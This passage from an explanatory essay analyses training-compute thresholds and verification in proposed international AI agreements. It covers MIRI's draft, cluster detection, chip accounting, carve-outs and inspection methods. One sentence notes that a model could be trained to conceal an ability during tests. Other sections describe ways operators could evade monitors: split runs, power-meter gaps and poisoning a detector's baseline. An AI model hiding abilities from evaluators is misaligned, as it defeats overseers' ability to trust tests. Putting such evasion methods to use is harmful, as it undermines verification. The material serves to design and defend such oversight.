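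Each treaty also had a commission to discuss disputes, but neither commission settled its largest dispute. The CFE commission met almost continuously from November 1990, and the Soviet Union made its first corrections through that process. The ABM Treaty's commission resolved other compliance questions, but years of talks there did not persuade the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar.

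In each case, the Soviet Union conceded when the United States was withholding an agreement that Moscow wanted. The delays hurt both sides because they also postponed weapons cuts that neither government disputed.

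## AI training and chip clusters below a threshold

The designers of Japan's Chidori class knew exactly how small a warship had to be to be exempt from the London treaty. An agreement limiting AI training would give developers a similar target, because it would have to state how much computation they may use without declaring it. MIRI's draft agreement has two such de minimis exemptions, for small training runs and small clusters of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives the full text and explains the choice of thresholds.

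### The exemptions in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues want to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Their draft sorts training by the number of FLOP:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no declaration |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers must declare the run, get approval and accept supervision |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless a carve-out applies |
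| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Before starting a training run in the middle band, a developer must show the technical body its training code and data and estimate how many FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods from an approved list. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's behavior is worrying.

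The other exemption covers hardware. Governments must declare every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them or work together over a network. Smaller clusters may stay outside the monitored data centres, but their owners must not join them into a larger cluster, move them around to avoid monitoring or use them for banned training.

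Scher and colleagues set the monitored threshold at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would not reach it by accident and because models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of some models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling. People could keep using them, since many are freely available to download, but could not train them much further.

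The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the ceiling as a gamble, because nobody knows how much computation it would take to build superintelligence. It recommends a cautious figure partly because governments might need one or two years to put an agreement into force, and by then developers would get more capable models from the same number of FLOP.

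The cluster limit is a compromise between safety and practicality. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would make dangerous training even harder, but it would require governments to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues expect even the limit of 16 to be hard to enforce, but say the technical body might have to lower it to 8.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. It acknowledges that a higher threshold would be easier to monitor, but says it gave this little weight. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave more weight to monitoring and exempted underground nuclear tests.

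### Counting the FLOP in a run

Inspectors would need to know the size of a run to tell whether it qualified for the exemption. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate it. One starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × running time in seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For example, 100 H100s running for ten days at 40 per cent utilisation perform about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, the total would be 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

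The other estimate starts from the model. For a typical language model, researchers use the approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. A model with one billion parameters would reach 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates, because a large difference between them could reveal a false declaration. They also recommend investigating any model that performs unusually well for the computation its developer reports. These checks only work on models that regulators know about. Neither estimate is exact, so it would be hard to tell whether a run close to a threshold had exceeded it, as it was for nuclear tests close to 150 kilotons.

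The chips in a run may also work at different levels of precision. An H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. MIRI's draft counts the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot bring a run under the threshold by using numbers with fewer bits.

Deciding which computation belongs to a model is harder, because developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another, or let a model improve by practising against itself. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They warn that any definition gives developers an incentive to design training that meets it on paper while defeating its purpose. They also found no standard counting method that works for every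 kind of model.

MIRI's draft leaves open whether separate training runs on the same model are added together. Its rules apply to a "training run", while its commentary refers to the total operations used to train an AI. If each run counted separately, a developer could give one model several exempt rounds of training. The EU's AI Act avoids this by referring to the cumulative computation used for training, much as the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests added together explosions that were close in time and place.

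### How long a small cluster would need

The limits on runs and on clusters work together, because a small cluster needs a long time to complete a large run. At full utilisation and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second. The time they need for 10^22 FLOP is therefore:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10^24 FLOP would take them a hundred times as long, or about two years. The table gives the same calculation for other cluster sizes and shows when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered clusters of each size.

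| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |

No real run achieves full utilisation. At 50 per cent, the times in the table double, so 16 H100s would need about two weeks for 10^22 FLOP and four years for 10^24, and 10,000 would need 56 hours for 10^24. At 40 per cent, the 16 chips would need 18 days and five years. But a developer who used 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent utilisation would match the times in the table. Scher and colleagues make this assumption and call it realistic but optimistic.

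An exempt cluster could therefore complete an exempt run easily but would take a very long time to exceed the ceiling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says that a 730-day run would be longer than any before it and might be detected. By the time it finished, the chips would be old and other developers might already have better models.

Clusters slightly above the exemption are a bigger problem. The draft requires governments to declare them within 120 days, but the timetable allows up to two years to find all those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 50 H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 FLOP in 234 days at full utilisation, or in about 19 months at 40 per cent, both within the two years allowed for finding it.

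### Higher thresholds in other proposals

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the MIRI draft with three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two also limit the speed of clusters, and the table converts those speed limits into H100-equivalents.

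| Proposal or law | Duties begin above | Ban begins above | Cluster duties begin above | Cluster ban begins above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | – | 10^25 FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
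| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | – | – | – |

The two laws in the table regulate models above a certain size but do not ban any for their size. Under the EU's act, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. In an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post, a reader pointed out that the post's ceiling is far below the size at which either law starts to regulate a model, and predicted political resistance. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety.

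Regulators in Europe also have a different aim from MIRI's. Erben and colleagues think a threshold should single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and recommend raising the European figure to 10^26 because the current one covers too many models. MIRI wants to keep every developer below a fixed level of capability. As training methods improve, singling out the most advanced models may require a higher threshold, while keeping capability below a fixed level requires a lower one.

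### Why small clusters are hard to find

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work with the Existential Risk Observatory, asked how large a hidden data centre must be before other countries can detect it. They worked out how much power and cooling facilities with 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents would each need, and then how many ordinary buildings have similar equipment.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside such a small building therefore stands out in a satellite image.

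A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units, of the kind that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have. Photographs from aircraft can be sharper than satellite images, but they show the same equipment, and the aircraft need permission to fly over.

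The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a test, it similarly found every facility above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four below that size. These four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, and one was a small university cluster.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small clusters than large ones, because many more sites draw similar amounts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much power around the clock, but inspectors could visit most of the candidates. About 100 H100s draw 0.1 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than that, and the United States alone has millions of commercial customers with similar demand.

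Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries could find most facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. They cannot rule out that a government could conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000. Scher and colleagues similarly thought intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000, were unsure about 1,000, and expected serious difficulty below 100.

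Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on one analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may have better methods, which would make detection easier than their study suggests. The study also leaves out consumer graphics chips, legal and commercial obstacles, and the problem of how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Some of these omissions make detection look easier than it would be.

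The draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, but searchers can reliably find only clusters about 600 times that size or larger. Even a large error in that estimate would leave a wide gap. Clusters in the gap are subject to the agreement, but satellite images and electricity data probably won't reveal them. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the ceiling on training compute in 12 days at full utilisation, or in about a month at 40 per cent.

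Governments that relied on searching alone could enforce only a much higher ceiling. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 117 days at full utilisation to reach 10^26 FLOP. A much larger violation would require either a very long run or a facility big enough to notice.

### Tracking the chips instead

Because so few companies can make advanced chips, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Besides the suppliers that MIRI names, only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. An account of all the chips in a country would resemble the material accountancy of a nuclear plant:

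chips that should exist = opening stock + new arrivals − exports − certified destruction

If inspectors found fewer chips than the account lists, the government would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could use the account to detect missing chips even if the chips would fit in an ordinary office, where a satellite search would not find them. With the account, even a single chip found out of place would be evidence of a violation, though weaker evidence than an untagged missile.

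MIRI's draft includes most of the rules needed for such an account. Governments would register the type, quantity, location and serial numbers of the chips in declared clusters and update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would certify that broken chips had been destroyed. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its production.

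The initial stock of chips is the least reliable figure in the accounting. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres located only about 15 per cent of all the chips.

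The small-cluster exemption also leaves the number of exempt chips unknown. Scher and colleagues considered a register of all loose chips but left it out because they expected few loose chips to remain once governments had declared the larger clusters. Without a register, a government with 50,000 missing chips could claim that they were all in exempt clusters around the country. The nuclear exemption in paragraph 37 prevents a similar claim by limiting the total amount of exempt material in each country, but the draft has no such limit for exempt chips. Adding one would require owners to register small clusters, although inspectors would not have to visit them.

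Tracking chip production would become more useful over time, because chips typically last only a few years and a hidden stock would gradually fail or become obsolete if its owner could not replace it. Searching for hidden chips would become less useful, because better training methods would let people do dangerous work with smaller and smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments controlled all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began.

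This advantage depends on full access to the factories. China is developing its own supply chain, so American inspectors would have to work in Chinese chip plants as well as Taiwanese ones. A secret factory is unlikely for now, since it would be larger and more complex than the data centres it supplied. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become more likely only if developers need far fewer or simpler chips.

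Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers could also combine exempt clusters for training that would otherwise need a large data centre. Rahman recommends limiting a cluster's memory as well as its computing power, along with chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblower protection. The memory limit in MIRI's draft serves this purpose, and the draft would also restrict research on training outside monitored facilities.

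Whistleblowers matter most where violations are hardest to detect from outside. The draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, let people report anonymously, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher and colleagues expect people on a secret project to be willing to report it because they worry about superintelligence. That is plausible in a country where such fears are common, but a government could choose staff who do not share them, especially for a small cluster, which needs very few people.

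### How a fixed exemption grows

Better training methods and data make the exemption for small runs more generous every year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time until 10^22 FLOP buys what 10^24 FLOP buys today is:

years = log 100 ÷ log r

Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year, from a 2024 study of language models. At that rate, an exempt training run could match a run at today's ceiling after about 4.2 years. The exemption would in effect have grown a hundredfold without any change to the text.

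Estimates of the rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year by comparing the computation used to build various models with the length of the tasks they can complete. This figure includes gains from refining a model after its main training, which many earlier estimates leave out, but part of the calculation relies on only two families of models.

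*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached similar capability with different amounts of computation. It estimates that the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

| Yearly reduction | Years until 10^22 FLOP buys what 10^24 does today |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 |
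| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 3.5 times | 3.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 2.0 |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery could make the exemption unsafe before the technical body could respond.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect the threshold to erode more slowly. It attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more in large runs than in small ones. Because the largest runs grew about fourfold each year, some of what looked like steady improvement in methods may have come from the growth in computation.

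An agreement that stopped this growth would then also stop some of the progress, and small exempt runs would benefit less than the average rate implies. But this evidence involves extrapolation from experiments, and Erben and colleagues think more efficient methods are likely to help runs of every size. Negotiators could reasonably plan for a rate of 3 times a year and prepare for 6 times.

### Lowering the thresholds

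The simplest remedy is to lower the thresholds as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could do so immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The technical body could decide when a change was necessary by testing models from the supervised band to see what developers could now achieve with a given number of FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggest that European regulators review their threshold twice a year.

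Either the United States or China could block a change to the threshold by withholding approval, perhaps because its own developers had the most to lose. A formula in the agreement would avoid a new negotiation for each change, but it would have to predict a rate that researchers estimate at anywhere from a factor of 2 to 10 a year. The two methods could be combined by having the threshold fall by a factor of 3 each year unless both governments agreed on another figure. Neither government alone could then keep the exemption from shrinking.

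A falling threshold also becomes harder to enforce. If it fell by a factor of three each year, the monitored threshold would drop from 10^22 to about 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP after three years, an amount of computation that a single H100 could perform in a little over four days. The cluster limit would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one. Ordinary users would begin to break the rules by accident, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, or that it would be right to try.

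### Restricting research

The draft therefore also tries to slow progress by restricting the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scientists could still work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues admit that research bans are controversial and usually a bad idea, but argue that limits on computation cannot last without one.

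Scher and colleagues think such a ban is verifiable because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and suggest that inspectors could interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. But a few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new idea, and the paper concedes that intelligence services might not notice a small group. There would also be disputes over whether research improves a medical model or AI in general, much as there have been over the meaning of "law enforcement", which the Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't define.

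The exemption for small runs makes this research ban harder to enforce. Developers must use approved methods in runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody checks the methods used in smaller runs. Researchers could test forbidden ideas in runs they do not have to declare. These experiments would reveal less if the largest gains appear only in large runs, but some useful methods would still show up at small scale. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much a research ban would slow the decline in the computation needed to future research, so the ban's main benefit remains unproven.

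### Setting the thresholds higher

Governments could instead set limits that they can enforce now. Another reader of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post argued for this using a hypothetical in which 10^20 FLOP is enough to build superintelligence. One H100 could perform that many operations in about 28 hours. The reader argued that preventing this everywhere would be so impractical that an agreement should not depend on it.

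A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, as Miotti and Aguirre propose, is much easier to police. Even at full utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach it, and 100,000 would need 117 days. To exceed it quickly, a violator would need a facility that satellites can probably see. Higher thresholds would also exempt universities and small companies and let inspectors concentrate on a few large sites.

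MIRI objects that an easily enforced limit can still permit something catastrophic. Nobody can say whether a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be safe, and the proposed ceiling of 10^27 FLOP allows ten times that. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how developers train new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive checks, and that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing model is not doing dangerous work.

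High thresholds also become less effective over time. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP after about 4.2 years. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform that much computation in 117 days at full utilisation, and searchers would probably not find the cluster.

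## AI training permitted above a ceiling

A low ceiling like MIRI's would also stop some large training runs that few people consider dangerous, such as training a model to read medical scans. Several proposals therefore conditionally permit some training above their ceilings. Inspectors would know where these runs take place, whereas they often would not know where small hidden clusters are. But a large run would no longer prove a violation, so inspectors would have to confirm that it was the run the agreement allowed.

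### What MIRI's draft still permits

Under Article IV of MIRI's draft, the technical body may grant carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. A carve-out can permit runs above the 10^24 FLOP ceiling under the body's supervision. It can also make approval the normal outcome for certain runs between the monitored threshold and the ceiling. The United States and China can each veto a carve-out.

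The article does not limit the size or number of these runs, set an expiry date or define what makes an activity safe. Scher and colleagues leave many details to later annexes, so negotiators could still add such limits. Without them, the exemptions would be more like the exceptions the Joint Commission granted Iran than the fixed nuclear allowance of one kilogram.

Existing models would also stay in use, and people could train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The limit is therefore about 2 to 2.5 per cent of their original training compute and is meant to rule out large changes to the models.

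This limit covers only training that changes a model's parameters. Users could still get better results from an old model by writing better prompts or letting it use more computation per question. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a shift towards using more computation when models are run could weaken their agreement. They wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Governments would have to repeat that assessment before signing, because the agreement would also leave newer models in use.

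### Licences and one exempt laboratory

Other proposals would license large runs. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty under which developers above a compute threshold must pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This treaty would routinely permit large runs, whereas MIRI's draft would require an exception to a ban for each one.

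In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most concentrated exemption, which would go to a single international laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Its member governments would ban training above about 10^24 FLOP everywhere else and require cloud-computing companies to block it. The laboratory would first look for safer designs that match existing models, starting from systems like GPT-4. It would build more capable models only after proving those designs safe, and its members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the laboratory would start at over ten times the ceiling for everyone else.

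Permitting runs above the ceiling at only one site simplifies inspection, because any such run elsewhere would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar advantage because it confines most production of the most dangerous chemicals it covers to one small facility in each country.

The laboratory's discoveries would be harder to contain than its chips. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a method for getting the same capability from a smaller model would be dangerous if it leaked, because others could apply it to the largest models. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They also concede that a monopoly might slow safety research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Inspectors would then have more sites where a large run might be lawful.

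*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) combines the same laboratory with a global compute cap, so that its researchers would not have to race against anyone. It also tasks the laboratory with preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. The main beneficiary of the exemption would then help enforce the ban on everyone else, so other governments might doubt its accusations.

Some proposals also limit the exempt laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge in which only a joint laboratory may train above 10^23 FLOP, and even it may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 250 times the limit for everyone else.

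### The dispute over exceptions

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ceiling on training with "No exceptions for governments and militaries", as the technology news site Futurism reported. He argued that if the United States acted first, it would need to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. An exemption for the American military would suggest that the United States was seeking one.

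Yudkowsky said that if he could write the laws freely, he might make one exception, for AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet or to the point where it started to talk or plan. He would drop the exception if it complicated matters. His conditions are more useful to an inspector than the purpose alone, because they can look at the training data and see whether a model talks.

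MIRI's 2025 draft is more permissive. It does not exempt militaries from the ceiling, but it allows less intrusive inspection of data centres that matter to national security. Foreign inspectors might have less physical access there and rely more on automated monitoring. Scher and colleagues expect this to make the agreement more acceptable to armed forces and intelligence agencies, but admit that others may see it as unfair. If inspectors could learn very little about a military site, its owner would have something close to the exception that Yudkowsky ruled out.

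Supporters argue that carve-outs preserve benefits and encourage governments to join. Under MIRI's draft, a country that accepts supervision may keep using its AI chips, while a country that stays outside cannot buy chips from members. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues for hard limits on computation alongside continued development of "Tool AI", systems that do not combine high autonomy, broad abilities and superhuman intelligence. He expects these tools to improve medicine, science and education.

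Aguirre's argument supports exempting a kind of system rather than a purpose. A model that can only read scans would qualify, but a highly autonomous general-purpose model would not, even if its developer sold it to hospitals. The argument also doesn't show that these benefits require training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Existing models and smaller specialised ones might provide many of them.

The main objection to carve-outs is that they legitimise the hardware and skills needed for a breakout. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, working at 40 per cent utilisation, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours and 10^26 in about 29 days. If a government openly abandoned the agreement, other countries would have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments instead dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to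 rebuild.

Most of the danger of a breakout comes from the permission to keep chips for running existing models, and that permission would remain even if the agreement had no exemptions for training. Exemptions add experienced training teams, working software and fast connections between chips, all of which would shorten a breakout. But banning all large training would not make a breakout slow while so many chips remained.

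Koopmanschap and Barten regard completely shutting down a data centre as a reliable last resort, because the operator can cut power to every chip from one point. But this is little help if the operator is working with the government that is breaking the agreement. MIRI's draft would also let the Executive Council disable chips remotely, using mechanisms that Scher and colleagues thought might take two to five years to develop. As with challenge inspections, the United States or China could probably veto the shutdown of its own chips, unless the Council had delegated the decision in advance.

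### Checking one permitted run

Suppose a developer wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times MIRI's ceiling. Training would take about 15 days on 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The draft's rules for supervised runs show roughly how inspectors would check the run.

As in any supervised run, the developer would declare its code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run. Inspectors could read sensitive material, such as patient records, only under supervision, and a log would record who had seen what. They could not remove storage devices. Using a method that is not on the approved list might be evidence of forbidden research. The technical body could approve a set of small changes in advance, so that the developer could fix routine problems without a new application.

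During the run, inspectors at the site would have to confirm that the chips were running the declared code. There is plenty of precedent for on-site monitoring. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. But inspectors cannot tell what code chips are running by looking at them.

One answer is to recompute samples of the work. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next using the declared code and data, and compare the results. Suppose the developer falsified 5 per cent of the intervals. If inspectors checked 60 at random, their chance of finding at least one false interval would be:

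1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If the run had 1,000 intervals, these checks would take about 6 per cent as much computation as the original run. Like random checks of missile tags, they can expose a false record but cannot detect unrecorded work.

The inspectors also need a data centre for the recomputation. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say both sides must trust it not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order". Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include recomputation, while four include approval before training and seven include on-site inspectors.

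When the run ends, the technical body can ask for the finished model and test it. It must first check that this is the model the run produced, since a developer could hand over a weaker one. Some NVIDIA chips have a protected mode that could run only code both sides had approved and keep each side's secrets from the other, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a powerful government.

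The tests would then have to show that a model declared as medical had only medical abilities. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A medical model's failure to write software or plan an experiment would therefore support the developer's declaration. But a developer could train a model to conceal an ability during tests.

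| Step | What inspectors check | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Code, data and expected FLOP | Proposal that needs no new technology |
| Approved techniques | Methods used in the code | Proposal that needs an agreed list |
| Prior approval | Whether the run fits its carve-out | Proposal that needs no new technology |
| Inspectors on site | Chips, connections and staff activity | Existing practice in other industries |
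| Measurement of chip activity | Whether the chips are training a model | Laboratory prototypes |
| Recomputation of samples | Whether the record of the run is true | Proposal that needs a trusted data centre |
| Tests of the finished model | What the model can do | Existing practice, but unreliable |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds a gap between the checks that are ready and those a treaty would need. It adds that tests of models or their output will eventually have to supplement controls based only on training computation.

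### A prototype that detects training

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests one of the missing technologies. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current to an AI chip using a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. Kimpson then trained software on the current drawn when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and used it to check for anything different.

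The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between declared work and hidden training, the software detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate would be a problem at a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own sensor and the same rate applied, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would need a way to combine the signals, such as reacting only when many chips raise an alarm together. The operator could also defeat the method by secretly training a model during the initial recording. The software can then learn to treat training as normal, and it would miss later violations without raising more alarms.

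Even a perfect method of using electrical current to distinguish training from other work would be of limited use for checking a carve-out. Training would be part of the declared work at a site with permission to train a medical model, so inspectors might not be able to tell from the current that the developer had switched to another model.

### Why purpose is harder to check than amount

Inspectors can estimate the amount of computation from the hardware without knowing what the model is for. The model's purpose depends on the data, the training method and how people will later use it. A medical model must understand ordinary language to answer doctors' questions, so its training may have much in common with a general-purpose model's.

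*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Inspectors could use this record as evidence of whether a declaration was correct, but they would still need a separate way to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

Some exemptions are easier to check than others. Training data for self-driving cars consists largely of recordings from roads, so a large amount of internet text would be suspicious. Safety research is the hardest case. A laboratory may have to train a model further to find out whether more training would make it dangerous, so even an honest safety project could produce the kind of model the ceiling is meant to prevent. Storing the model securely and requiring the laboratory to destroy it afterwards would reduce this risk more than judging the researchers' motives.

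### A year's computation at one site

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to account for the use of permitted chips. A data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. This resembles material accountancy at a nuclear plant, except that past computation cannot be measured again at the end of the year as nuclear material can.

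Take a declared site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and 40 per cent utilisation. In a year it performs:

100,000 × (989 × 10^12) × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

If inspectors can account for 97 per cent of the site's computation, the other 3 per cent is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 37 times MIRI's ceiling. They would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent to leave less than one run at the ceiling unexplained.

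The yearly figure does not show what accounts for the unexplained total. It could be one large run, 37 runs at the ceiling, or thousands of runs small enough to need no declaration. It could also come from failed jobs, poor records or measurement error. A developer could split one large run into short sessions spread over several months, because it can save a model and resume training later.

More frequent accounts would help, but only up to a point. The site performs about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a 3 per cent error is about 10^23 FLOP. If the daily errors were random, they would partly cancel out, leaving a typical error of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP over a year, or twice the ceiling. If a cheater hid 10^23 FLOP of work every day, the total after ten days would be about three times the typical random error for that period. Inspectors would then have good reason to suspect a violation, but the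 developer could already have completed a run of 10^24 FLOP.

The figure of 3 per cent is optimistic if inspectors rely on electricity meters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a perfect meter could miss. Because the energy needed for an operation varies with the data and the number format, an operator can do the declared work with less electricity than inspectors expect and use the remainder for hidden training. The amount of training an operator can hide this way grows with the amount of declared work.

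Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster number format. They also found a schedule that would actually hide at least 41 per cent. With the strictest additional checks, such as repeating the declared work under the same conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell from 116 to 5.9 per cent.

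These percentages are shares of the chips' full capacity, which in the example is about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year. If the best result also held for H100s, 5.9 per cent would be about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP a year, enough for more than 180 runs at the ceiling.

### Limiting what the chips can do

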